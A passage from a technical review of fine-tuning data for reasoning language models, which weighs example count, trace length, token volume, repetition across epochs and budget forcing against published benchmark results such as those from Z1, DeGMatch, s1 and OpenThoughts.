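|---|---|---|
| Example count (N) | Length and volume both double | b |
| Mean length (L) | Count and volume both double | a |
| Token volume (V) | Length doubles, count halves | b − a |

If only the total amount of text matters, *a* and *b* are equal, and using fewer, longer examples at a fixed volume doesn't change the score. If only the number of examples matters, *b* is zero and the same change lowers the score. If lengthening responses helps more than adding the same amount of text as new examples, *b* is larger than *a*. An experiment with a fixed example count, such as Shen and colleagues' series from 1,500 to 12,000 tokens, measures only *b*, while a token-matched comparison measures *b* − *a* directly.

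Adding examples of the same kind also adds tokens. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) went from 5,000 to 15,000 examples on two company datasets, which lowered the loss on held-out examples by about 20% on one and 8% on the other. Token counts rose almost in proportion, so the gain could come from more examples or more tokens. Comparing their four datasets doesn't separate the two effects either, because the datasets cover different tasks. At equal example counts, they differ by a factor of 18 to 23 in response tokens, and the ones with more tokens improved less. O'Neill and colleagues therefore warn that a scaling exponent fitted to examples may not agree with one fitted to tokens.

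More examples usually mean more updates, as *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) notes of its own results, and this remains true when token counts are matched. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fixes the number of updates, but it compares more distinct examples with more passes over fewer examples, not with longer examples.

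### Three sets of 74 million tokens

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Z1*, ran a token-matched comparison on reasoning traces. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on data from a set of 107,000 programming problems with traces by QwQ-32B-Preview. Three subsets contained 74 million tokens each: one of the longest traces, one of the shortest, and one chosen at random. LiveCodeBench, one of the three tests, consists of 880 programming-contest problems. The last column gives the average number of tokens the trained model wrote while reasoning.

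| Training set | N | L | V | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | MATH500 | Average | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest | 33,000 | 2,216 | 74 million | 42.4 | 32.7 | 77.2 | 50.8 | 1,617 |
| Random | 64,000 | 1,156 | 74 million | 41.9 | 34.1 | 74.4 | 50.1 | 1,390 |
| Shortest | 90,000 | 807 | 74 million | 39.4 | 34.1 | 73.8 | 49.1 | 1,257 |
| Random | 16,000 | 1,157 | 19 million | 40.9 | 32.2 | 72.4 | 48.5 | 1,236 |
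| Full pool | 107,000 | 1,159 | 124 million | 47.5 | 35.3 | 76.4 | 53.1 | 1,507 |

Yu and colleagues have thin evidence for their conclusion that trace length is critical. They base it on average scores, where the model trained on the longest traces beat the one trained on the shortest by 1.7 points. But the model trained on the shortest traces solved 12 more problems on LiveCodeBench, the only one of the three tests in the same field as the training data. The average also gives each GPQA question more than four times the weight of a LiveCodeBench problem. Of all 1,578 problems, the model trained on the longest traces solved 758, the one trained on random traces 755, and the one trained on the shortest 747.

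Yu and colleagues used greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable token, and took one answer per question. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the 1.7-point gap would be about 2 points. The actual error is probably somewhat smaller because both models answered the same questions, but the gap could still easily be noise.

The shortest and longest subsets also overlap. Together they contain 123,000 examples from a pool of 107,000, so about 16,000 must be in both. These shared examples make up nearly half of the longest set and account for about 24 million of the 74 million tokens in each set. The overlap makes any effect of length look smaller. The subsets also differ in their choice of problems and number of updates, so the comparison doesn't isolate length. At the same batch size and number of epochs, the shortest set gives 2.7 times as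 many updates as the longest.

Increasing the number of examples at a constant mean length had a larger effect, raising scores from 48.5 to 50.1 to 53.1 as the volume grew from 19 to 74 to 124 million tokens. In the formula, *a* is about 1.7 points per doubling and *b* − *a* is about 1.1, with a standard error of up to 1.4. These estimates are consistent with a small extra benefit from length, but also with only total tokens mattering. The estimate of *a* is uncertain because almost two thirds of the last increase comes from 11 more correct answers on GPQA.

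Yu and colleagues capped reasoning at about 4,096 tokens, then added a phrase that made the model answer. The model trained on the longest traces averaged 2,695 tokens on GPQA, compared with 1,979 for the one trained on the shortest, so it probably hit the cap more often. A higher cap might therefore have widened its lead.

How much a model writes also affects its score, even when its training stays the same. When Yu and colleagues tightened the cap on the full-pool model's output, its average GPQA reasoning fell from 2,470 tokens to 1,548 and its score fell from 47.5% to 41.9%. That 5.6-point drop is larger than the GPQA gap between any two of the 74-million-token sets. Any benefit of long training traces may therefore come partly from getting the model to write more.

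These sets are also very different from s1K. Even the smallest has 16,000 examples, and the mean length in the longest set is less than half of s1K's mean of 4,700 tokens. *Z1* therefore provides little evidence about fine-tuning on a thousand very long traces.

### Matching long mathematics traces

Results from *DeGMatch* come much closer to that case. The paper mainly evaluates a selector that picks examples suited to a particular target test, but it also reports token and example counts for sets of five sizes, so the sets can be matched afterwards. The pool has 93,000 mathematics problems with DeepSeek-R1 traces, and the student is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. Token counts include the prompts. Scores are averages over the AIME contests of 2024, 2025 and 2026, where one problem is worth 1.1 points.

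| Example count | Random: tokens | Random: score | Longest: tokens | Longest: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.1 million | 26.6 | 17.7 million | 28.3 |
| 3,000 | 18.0 million | 30.0 | 49.7 million | 34.5 |
| 5,000 | 30.1 million | 33.4 | 78.8 million | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 60.3 million | 34.8 | 142.3 million | 39.6 |
| 15,000 | 90.0 million | 37.1 | 196.1 million | 39.7 |

The longest traces beat random ones by 1.7 to 4.8 points at every example count. Matching on tokens removes the advantage. The 1,000 longest traces scored 28.3, while 3,000 random ones with almost the same number of tokens scored 30.0. The 3,000 and 5,000 longest scored 34.5 and 36.3. No random set has exactly as many tokens as either of these, but interpolating between the random scores gives about 34.4 and 36.3.

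Fitting the formula to all ten scores by least squares gives about 3.0 points per doubling of example count and 2.4 per doubling of length. Every score is within about 1.2 points of its fitted value. The two effects are nearly equal, as they would be if only the amount of text mattered. But more examples also mean more updates, which may have helped the random sets, so length could have some value of its own that doesn't show up in this comparison.

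Six sets of 30 to 36 million tokens allow a second check. RSR selects traces by how surprising their tokens are to the student, and RDS+ selects them by similarity to the target problems. TEMP, Jin and colleagues' method, adds noise to the weights.

| Selection | Example count | Mean length | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSR | 10,000 | 3,500 | 34.9 million | 29.7 |
| Random | 5,000 | 6,000 | 30.1 million | 33.4 |
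| TEMP | 5,000 | 6,400 | 32.0 million | 34.6 |
| RDS+ | 3,000 | 11,600 | 34.8 million | 33.8 |
| Random, with DeGMatch's lengths | 3,000 | 11,800 | 35.3 million | 33.7 |
| DeGMatch | 3,000 | 12,000 | 36.1 million | 34.8 |

Going from 5,000 traces of about 6,000 tokens to 3,000 traces of about 12,000 made no clear difference. The 10,000 short traces scored about four points lower, which could mean that traces can be too short to use tokens efficiently. But RSR selected them on criteria other than length, and it may have picked less useful problems. Testing a random sample of short traces would help separate the two explanations.

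Token volume stops predicting the score at the upper end. Training on the 15,000 longest traces instead of the 10,000 longest added 54 million tokens but raised the score by only 0.1 points. A publicly released model trained on the whole pool of 561 million tokens scored 39.4, about the same as the model trained on the 10,000 longest. DeGMatch's own selection of 10,000 examples reached 41.4 with 98 million tokens, so the choice of examples matters as well.

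The pattern doesn't hold for programming. With 3,000 examples, the longest traces contained 1.8 times as many tokens as random ones, but training on them gave lower scores, 16.3 against 19.4 on LiveCodeBench and 13.7 against 15.5 on problems from the contest site CodeForces. More examples did help on CodeForces, where training on the full 26,000 gave 21.1. *Z1*'s weakest result for long traces was also on LiveCodeBench, and Guha and colleagues found that selecting code questions by answer length did no better than choosing them at random. In science, choosing the longest 5,000 traces nearly tripled the tokens but added just over a point on each of two tests. Token count alone may therefore predict results reasonably well in mathematics but poorly in other subjects.

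### Shorter traces for the same problems

Choosing traces by length also changes which problems a model trains on. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this in an experiment with 935 problems. Qwen3-8B solved each problem with and without the correct answer in its prompt. The traces written with the answer were about 5,800 characters shorter, and training on them gave 79.6% on MATH500. Training on traces written without the answer but matched to the shorter length gave 95.0%, within 0.4 points of the result with full-length traces.

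Cutting the text therefore barely lowered the score, while the way the model wrote it changed the score by 15 points. However, this is a fairly easy test for short traces because the method is self-distillation, in which a model is trained on its own output. The student could therefore already reason this way and had little room to improve on MATH500.

In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) controlled both the problems and the content of the traces. Each synthetic problem is a chain of additions, subtractions and multiplications. An explicit trace shows every operation and its result. A composed trace combines two or four operations in one step and omits the results in between, while an implicit trace also omits the intermediate operations. The researchers trained the models on chains of 8, 16 and 24 operations, then tested them on chains of 32 to 104.

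The more operations a trace packed into each step, the more training examples the models needed to reach the same accuracy. Solutions to real competition problems, rewritten by another model in the two compressed styles, gave a similar result. More examples can therefore make up for shorter traces to some extent, but Matsutani and colleagues compare training steps rather than tokens. If traces are half as long, the token volume stays the same when they need twice as many examples and doubles when they need four times as many. The experiment doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth.

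A model may also learn more from some tokens than from others. Hou and colleagues tested one version of this idea in on-policy distillation by comparing training problems that produced very different token entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. When a length limit made the number of training tokens nearly equal, the high-entropy problems gave no significant advantage.

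### A scaling law in total tokens

Lagasse and colleagues propose a formula for predicting accuracy after fine-tuning:

accuracy = A × V^β × M^γ + E, where V = N × L

M is the model's size, E is a baseline accuracy, and A, β and γ are constants estimated from experiments. The experiments on dataset composition used sets of nearly equal volume sampled from BRICC, a collection of 1,530 short texts labelled for gender bias.

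| Set | N | L | V | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few long | 171 | 67.6 | 11,558 | 0.278 |
| Balanced | 347 | 33.3 | 11,545 | 0.294 |
| Many short | 455 | 25.4 | 11,570 | 0.294 |

For a given model, the formula predicts nearly the same accuracy for all three sets, because their volumes differ by only 0.2%. The balanced set has slightly fewer tokens than the set of long texts but higher accuracy, so no positive β can rank the sets correctly.

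The formula can match these results only with different constants for each kind of set, and that is how Lagasse and colleagues fit it. They choose E separately for each sampling strategy, from values between 0.20 and 0.30, and then estimate the rest by regression. An E of 0.250 for the long texts and 0.266 for the other two sets would reproduce the gap exactly with all the other constants equal. Lagasse and colleagues report that β and γ also vary with the strategy, but they don't publish the values. The formula therefore can't tell a developer what would happen after swapping long examples for short ones. A version with separate exponents could:

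accuracy = A × N^p × L^q × M^γ + E

Their law is the special case where *p* = *q*, which is the same assumption as *a* = *b* in the simpler formula for scores.

The result that many short texts do better has little bearing on reasoning traces. The texts in the longest sets averaged 68 tokens, and the models had between 135 million and 1 billion parameters. In a classification task, the text is the input and the response is normally just a label, whereas in a reasoning set the model is trained to predict every token of the trace. If the loss covered only the labels, the "many short" set gave the models 455 labels to learn from and the "few long" set only 171, so the two sets weren't matched in trained tokens.

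The accuracies are also suspiciously low. About four fifths of the BRICC texts carry the same label, so a model that always predicted that label would get about 80% right on a test with the same mix. A second experiment used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The accuracies were 0.33 and 0.34. The paper lists the same three volumes for this experiment, but multiplying the reported counts and lengths gives about 2,350 tokens for the few long texts and 1,720 for the many short ones, so those sets apparently did not contain equal numbers of tokens.

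*Market-Driven Subset Selection for Budgeted Training* (Jha, Leplat and Phan, 2025) used somewhat longer texts, filling a 60,000-token budget with 117 to about 300 examples from GSM8K. After 100 updates, every model solved between 1.8% and 2.5% of the test problems, which is too close to zero to show whether example count or length mattered.

### Training on the prompts as well

Developers can also increase the number of trained tokens without adding examples or lengthening responses, by including the prompts in the loss. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared this with the usual method, training on responses only, on Llama-2-7B. In each cell, the first score is for responses only and the second is for prompts and responses. AlpacaEval 1.0 is an earlier version of AlpacaEval that uses text-davinci-003's answers as the baseline.

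| Training set | Example count | AlpacaEval 1.0 win rate | Average of 18 other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LESS, chosen for MMLU | 13,533 | 4.42 / 9.78 | 47.18 / 47.84 |
| LESS, chosen for TyDi QA | 13,533 | 5.12 / 10.10 | 48.21 / 48.70 |
| AlpaGasus, from Dolly | 9,229 | 21.54 / 30.77 | 45.54 / 48.00 |
| AlpaGasus, from Dolly | 2,996 | 13.42 / 15.11 | 46.58 / 48.95 |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 33.06 / 32.94 | 48.79 / 49.60 |

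The extra tokens helped most when the prompts were long and the responses short. When Shi and colleagues varied the number of examples while keeping prompts about ten times as long as responses, the extra tokens helped more in smaller sets. LIMA is also small, but its responses are long, and the extra tokens barely changed the AlpacaEval score of the model trained on it.

Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training examples instead of learning something more general. With prompts in the loss, the models fitted their training data less closely but predicted new instruction data better, and they copied less from the training responses in their answers. The scores on the 18 other tasks support this explanation. Llama-2-7B averaged 49.32 before any fine-tuning, so in every set except LIMA the extra tokens mainly reduced the damage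 from fine-tuning.

Prompt tokens therefore don't work like additional demonstrations, and they aren't interchangeable with response tokens. They are also unlikely to matter much for sets such as s1K and LIMO. A competition problem is usually no longer than a paragraph, while its trace runs to thousands of tokens, so including the prompts would hardly change the amount of text the model learns to predict.

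## Is it better to add new examples or to repeat the ones at hand?

A developer with 1,000 traces and time to train on 16,000 can repeat each trace 16 times or pay for 15,000 new ones. Both choices involve about the same number of token exposures, but the second has 16 times the token volume. s1 and LIMO repeated their examples for 5 and 15 epochs, respectively, without testing the alternative. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues compare the two choices directly.

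### The same number of updates with fewer examples

Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned three models that had only been pretrained, using distilled traces on mathematics, code, instruction following and general conversation. From these traces, they drew random sets of 200, 400, 800 and so on up to 51,200 examples, with each set containing all the smaller ones. They updated the weights after every example, so one epoch on 51,200 examples and 128 epochs on 400 examples both give 51,200 updates. Random samples from one pool should have similar mean lengths, so the two runs also process about the same number of tokens, counting repeats, but the amount of distinct text differs by a factor of 128. Every run started from the original model and had its own full learning-rate schedule.

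The table gives average accuracy on AIME24, AIME25 and GPQA Diamond for runs of 51,200 updates. The brackets show token accuracy, the percentage of tokens that the model's top prediction gets right in a sample of the training responses.

| Epochs | Example count | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 (75.7) | 15.0 (76.6) | 8.4 (76.6) |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 (78.8) | 18.9 (79.4) | 16.2 (81.5) |
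| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 (84.1) | 25.4 (84.2) | 21.8 (88.5) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 (92.2) | 33.4 (91.6) | 29.1 (96.1) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 (98.0) | 37.6 (97.7) | 25.7 (99.9) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 (100) | 36.2 (100) | 22.9 (100) |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9 (100) | 34.4 (100) | 18.7 (100) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 (100) | 30.4 (100) | 12.4 (100) |

On AIME24 alone, Olmo3-7B scored 17.7% after one epoch on 51,200 examples and 42.3% after 16 epochs on 3,200. Cutting the set to 400 examples did not change the model's average score.

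The gains stop at about the point where the model has memorised its training text. By then its loss on held-out traces is well above its starting value, which developers would normally take as a sign of overfitting. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest watching token accuracy instead and adding epochs until it approaches 100%. They leave open the question of why memorising a few hundred traces should help with new problems.

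The stopping rule would be slightly late for Qwen3-4B, which did best at eight epochs and lost more than half its score by 128. Qwen3-8B also declined after 16 epochs. The runs with the most epochs also have the fewest examples, so a lack of variety could explain the declines just as well as too many passes. Even at 128 epochs, both models scored higher than after a single epoch on the full set.

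### How much of the gain is learning to finish?

GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25%. After one epoch on 51,200 examples, Olmo3-7B scored 11.5%. A model can only score that far below chance if it often gives no answer. Indeed, models trained for one epoch finished just 24% of their responses within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. No training trace was longer than 10,000 tokens, so the unfinished responses were at least three times as long as anything the models had trained on.

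Kopiczko and colleagues give a full count for Olmo3-7B on GPQA Diamond, with four attempts at each of the 198 questions. The overall scores are two to eight points higher than in their main results, presumably because they come from a separate evaluation.

| Training | Finished (of 792) | Correct | Correct, % of all | Correct, % of finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch, 51,200 examples | 244 | 105 | 13.3 | 43.0 |
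| 4 epochs, 12,800 examples | 488 | 223 | 28.2 | 45.7 |
| 16 epochs, 3,200 examples | 781 | 317 | 40.0 | 40.6 |

Repetition tripled the score, and it also tripled the number of finished answers. Among finished answers, accuracy hardly changed.

This doesn't prove that the models reason equally well, because they finished different questions. The one-epoch model probably finished the easier ones, so its 43% on a third of the attempts is less impressive than the 16-epoch model's 41% on nearly all of them. If every unfinished attempt had ended in a random guess, the one-epoch model would score 30.6% and the 16-epoch model 40.4%, and the gap would shrink from 27 points to 10. By this rough estimate, nearly two thirds of the improvement on GPQA comes from finishing. The true share may be higher, since a model that has already reasoned for 30,000 tokens should do better than guess. Budget forcing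 could have settled this, because it can also cut a model off at a set length and make it answer, but Kopiczko and colleagues didn't try it.

It's also unclear why the one-epoch models are so bad at stopping. Every run in the comparison trains the model on 51,200 response endings, which are all different in the one-epoch run and repeated in the others. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure helps a model learn the convention of concluding a long chain of reasoning, but that doesn't explain why 51,200 different examples aren't enough.

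An experiment with wrong answers fits the same explanation. The researchers had Qwen3-8B attempt mathematics problems, then trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on either 400 traces that reached a correct answer or 400 that didn't.

| Traces | AIME24 | AIME25 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.3 | 34.2 | 23.4 |
| Wrong answers | 40.0 | 33.3 | 29.3 |

Training on wrong answers did no harm, and repetition helped with both correct and wrong traces. Kopiczko and colleagues explain this by suggesting that the wrong traces come from harder problems. But a trace with a wrong answer also shows how to finish as well as a correct one does. If much of the benefit comes from learning to finish, it would matter little here whether the answers are correct. The six-point lead on GPQA may also reflect finishing more than science, since both scores are close to chance. An appendix to an earlier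 version of the paper described the opposite result, in which wrong traces lowered performance and weakened the benefit of repetition. The current version drops that description.

### Is one epoch a fair opponent?

The one-epoch runs are surprisingly weak. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 12.0% on AIME24 and 39.7% on GPQA Diamond before any fine-tuning. After one epoch on 51,200 traces, it scored 12.3% and 21.6% in Kopiczko and colleagues' tests. If the two evaluations are comparable, the training barely changed the AIME24 score and nearly halved the GPQA score, so the repeated sets beat a run that had gone wrong.

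Poor tuning of the learning rate is unlikely to explain why the single pass did worse. Kopiczko and colleagues chose the rate that worked best for one epoch on 51,200 examples and used it for every run, which gave the one-epoch run an advantage. The batch size of one is more of a concern because it produces many small, noisy updates (more than 160 times as many as s1's 315), and a single pass might do better with larger batches. Each setting had only one training run, so differences of a point or two between neighbouring rows mean little, but a gap of 20 points is too large to be luck.

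The study's data and models also limit how far the result applies to s1 and LIMO. The study excluded every sample above 10,000 tokens, so it doesn't show whether the longest traces, where finishing is presumably hardest to learn, need more repetition or less. s1 and LIMO also started from instruction-tuned models, which already end their answers reliably and so probably had less to gain from learning to finish.

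Ren and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a more typical batch size, and their one-epoch model worked. In each case, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 640 updates on mathematics traces from Qwen3-32B that all had correct answers.

| Example count | Epochs | Batch size | Examples shown | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 20,000 | 48.0 | 92.9 | 46.8 | 45.4 |
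| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 20,000 | 61.7 | 94.9 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 160,000 | 66.0 | 95.1 | 63.3 | 55.1 |

The first two rows have the same number of updates and about the same number of token exposures. Eight passes over an eighth of the data scored about 13 points higher on both AIME24 and GPQA Diamond than one pass over all of it. This is better evidence for repetition than the comparison with Olmo3-7B, because the one-epoch model here scores far above chance on GPQA and solves almost half of the AIME problems.

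Whether a model finishes its responses may still play a part. In Ren and colleagues' main training run, responses grew sharply longer at first and then shortened, and scores tended to be worst when responses were longest. Early on, the models kept exploring approaches that led nowhere. A model that has seen every trace only once may still be in that phase.

The third row keeps eight epochs and 640 updates but uses eight times as many distinct examples, and scores rise again by three to four points on the three harder tests. It also uses larger batches, so it processes eight times as much text, and the extra variety may not explain the whole gain.

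Ren and colleagues also looked for the point where repetition starts to hurt. Doubling the training to 16 epochs did no damage under the usual schedule, in which the learning rate falls towards zero. Doubling the learning rate and holding it constant did clear damage, and even mathematics scores fell. The number of epochs a model can take therefore depends on how much each one changes it, so 16 or 32 epochs from one study won't necessarily suit another.

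### When new examples start to pay

Kopiczko and colleagues report another set of runs that answers the developer's question more directly. They trained Olmo3-7B for either 6,400 or 25,600 updates on mathematics traces from one of two teachers, Qwen3-8B or the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. Compared with each 6,400-update run, a developer could use the additional updates either to repeat the same examples four times as often or to train on four times as many examples for the same number of epochs. The scores are averages over AIME24, AIME25 and GPQA Diamond.

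| Starting run | 8B teacher: start | More epochs | More examples | 0.6B teacher: start | More epochs | More examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 examples, 1 epoch | 10.6 | 24.1 | 13.3 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| 3,200 examples, 2 epochs | 17.3 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 4.8 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| 1,600 examples, 4 epochs | 22.1 | 35.5 | 24.1 | 6.9 | 20.8 | 6.5 |
| 800 examples, 8 epochs | 25.4 | 30.1 | 33.3 | 11.4 | 20.2 | 10.4 |

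With the stronger teacher, repeating examples helps far more than adding new ones when the model has trained for one, two or four epochs. After eight epochs, new examples help more, adding 7.9 points compared with 4.7 for more epochs. New examples therefore do little for a model that sees each one only once, but they help a good deal when it sees them often enough.

The only evidence for the reversal is a single row, and a 3.2-point difference between two single runs could be chance. Olmo3-7B showed no such reversal on the general-purpose traces, where 400 examples did as well as 3,200. Still, with the 8B teacher, the best result came from 400 examples at 6,400 updates (26.1%) and from 1,600 examples at 25,600 updates (35.5%).

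A larger set is only worth having if the teacher is good enough. With the 0.6B teacher, new examples raised the score by at most 1.6 points and twice lowered it slightly. The best score fell from 21.6% to 20.8% with the larger budget.

### Scaling to hundreds of thousands of traces

s1's own results table contains a reminder of what larger sets can do. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on AIME24, compared with 50.0% for s1 without budget forcing. It also led by 1.7 points on MATH500 and 5.5 on GPQA Diamond. Part of that lead may come from its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. When Muennighoff and colleagues used R1's traces too, in s1K-1.1, their model with budget forcing matched or slightly beat the distilled one on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, but it remained 16 points behind on AIME24, or about five problems. So 800 times as many examples made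 no visible difference on two tests and a large one on the hardest.

*OpenThoughts* shows a similar split. Guha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sets made with one data recipe, ranging from a few hundred examples to 1.2 million. These are the scores for the two largest sizes they list in full. The LiveCodeBench scores are for problems released between May 2023 and May 2024.

| Test | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples |
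|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 54.3 | 69.0 |
| AIME25 | 41.0 | 53.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 43.7 | 64.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| MATH500 | 89.0 | 90.0 |

With twelve times as many training examples, the model solved about four more problems on each AIME contest and scored 21 points higher on programming. Its MATH500 score barely changed, and Guha and colleagues note that this benchmark had begun to saturate, as it had in LIMO's test of training-set size.

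These results are compatible with the case for repetition, because Guha and colleagues also repeated their data. They tuned the training settings separately for different dataset sizes and chose 13 epochs for the smallest sets, 7 for sets of 1,000 to 3,000 examples, and 5 for larger sets. Their curve measures what new data adds for a model trained on each example at least five times. It doesn't isolate the effect of variety, since the largest run also processed about twelve times as many tokens as the run with 100,000 examples.

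*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the structure and quality of reasoning data matter more than its scale, and that more data can lower performance. The runs with the 0.6B teacher support this, and the s1 result is at least consistent with it, since the full pool brought no detectable gain over s1K. But the conclusion is too strong as general advice, because scores were still rising at the largest size tested in *OpenThoughts*, in Ren and colleagues' third run, and in Yu and colleagues' smaller comparison of programming traces.

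### New answers to old questions

A third option lies between repeating a trace and finding a new problem, which is to have the teacher solve the same problem again. This adds distinct tokens without adding questions. Guha and colleagues tested it with sets of 31,600 examples, taking one, four or 16 answers per question. At 16 answers, the set covers only about 2,000 questions. They also varied how strictly they removed duplicate questions beforehand. These are the science scores, with standard errors between 0.2 and 1.2 points:

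| Removal of duplicate questions | 1 answer each | 4 answers each | 16 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 45.4 | 50.9 |
| Exact duplicates | 47.5 | 49.6 | 49.7 |
| Near-duplicates as well | 49.5 | 46.0 | 48.8 |

Using a sixteenth as many questions didn't lower the scores, and the average over the three rows is highest with 16 answers per question. In mathematics, four answers did best and 16 came second. Guha and colleagues chose 16 for their final set because it produces more examples from a limited supply of good questions. The set's 1.2 million examples therefore cover only about 75,000 questions, so even the example count can overstate how many problems a model has practised on.

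None of these tests shows what happens if someone trains the model again, as developers often do with a released model. Sheikh (2026) added that step in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, a reply to Kopiczko and colleagues. Sheikh trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to competition problems, always for 140 updates of 32 examples. One version used 4,480 different solutions once each, while another used 579 solutions about eight times each. A third repeated the same 579 problems just as often, but with a different solution almost every time. Sheikh then gave each version one epoch of ordinary instruction tuning or, separately, a short but harsher version at three times the learning rate. The scores are for 221 of the harder MATH500 problems, with the model always made to start by reasoning.

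| Reasoning training | Before the later stage | After one ordinary epoch | After the harsher version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,480 solutions, seen once | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| 579 solutions, repeated | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 |
| 579 problems, new solutions | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 |

Only the model trained on repeated text lost accuracy. The third model had equally few problems, so the loss must have come from the repeated wording rather than the small number of problems. Repetition also reduced accuracy in further runs, on other models, and with traces from a stronger teacher, but the loss ranged from about 13 to 61 points under the harsher version. Sheikh also cites work by Kang and colleagues in which more epochs improved scores at first but led to worse scores after later reinforcement learning.

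Five updates of reasoning training (160 examples) restored almost all of the lost accuracy, and mixing a few of the original solutions into a milder later stage prevented the loss. Sheikh used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the model's weights, so full fine-tuning, as in s1 and LIMO, could cause larger or smaller losses.

This experiment couldn't show any benefit from repetition, because the model already solved 94.7% of the problems before training. Sheikh also tested a harder task, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens, which the model almost always failed before training. Training once on different solutions led to 66.3% accuracy, while repeating a small set led to 37.9%. Kopiczko and colleagues found the reverse on competition problems. The model trained on new solutions to the repeated problems scored in between, so on this task more varied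 problems and more varied text both helped.

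## What does a model learn from a long trace?

Training repeatedly on a few hundred traces can improve a model's reasoning as much as training on thousands, and in one experiment traces with wrong answers worked about as well as traces with correct ones. So it isn't obvious what the model learns from the traces. At least four explanations are possible, and they predict different results when researchers damage the traces, shorten them or change how long the model reasons at test time.

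| What the model gains | What should happen if this is the main cause |
|---|---|
| More training signal, because a long trace has more tokens to predict | Removing text lowers accuracy roughly in line with the amount removed |
| A habit of writing more | Any training text of the same length works, and making the model write more at test time helps without further training |
| A way of working, with checks, backtracking and changes of approach | Wrong numbers do little harm, but disordered steps do a lot |
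| The mathematics in the steps | Wrong numbers and wrong conclusions do serious harm |

Comparing long traces with short ones can't show why the long ones help. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, and separately on short solutions from NuminaMath. The long traces raised its AIME24 score from 16.7% to 40.0%, while the short solutions lowered it to 13.3%. Any of four differences could explain this result. The long traces contained more text, more checking and more worked steps, and they increased the model's output from 825 tokens per AIME24 problem to more than 13,000.

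### More reasoning without more training

If the habit of writing more is what counts, making a trained model write more should help without any new data. Muennighoff and colleagues built a method for this, called budget forcing, into s1. A reasoning model writes a special marker at the end of its trace, before the answer. To lengthen a trace, the software blocks that marker and adds "Wait", and the model continues from there. To shorten a trace, the software inserts the marker followed by "Final Answer:", so that the model gives its best answer so far. In one example, s1 first counted two r's in "raspberry". After the added "Wait", it reread the word and counted three.

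| s1 at test time | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget forcing | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Upper limit of about 30,000 tokens only | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Forced to continue twice, no word added | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Forced to continue twice with "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Best reported setting | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

The best setting solved two more AIME24 problems than s1 alone. It also answered six more GPQA questions, two of them because the upper limit makes the model answer when its trace would otherwise loop. The limit alone accounts for the whole gain on MATH500. The remaining gains, two AIME24 problems and four GPQA questions, could come from the extra reasoning or from luck. By comparison, training on s1K had increased the number of AIME24 problems solved by seven.

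In the row without an added word, the traces were also forced to continue, but the model solved 14 fewer MATH500 problems than with the upper limit alone. Extra tokens evidently don't help unless something prompts the model to use them well. Even with "Wait", the benefit levels off by about the sixth continuation, and blocking the marker too often can send the model into repetitive loops.

Cutting traces short lowers accuracy, as it did for the model in *Z1*, so a model trained on long traces needs enough tokens to write them. But generating more text at test time can't replace the training. When Muennighoff and colleagues gave the original Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 64 attempts at each question and took its most common answer, it still scored lower than s1.

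When the length of s1's answers isn't forced, the relationship reverses. In the resampling test on AIME24, its shorter answers were more often right. Muennighoff and colleagues needed an average of 655 attempts to get each answer under the strictest limit, 3,500 tokens. They also examined one problem that the model got right under a 4,000-token limit and wrong under an 8,000-token limit. The shorter trace went straight to the correct approach, while the longer one kept backtracking.

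The two findings are compatible. A little more checking at the end of a finished trace may catch a mistake, but many traces are long because the reasoning has already gone wrong.

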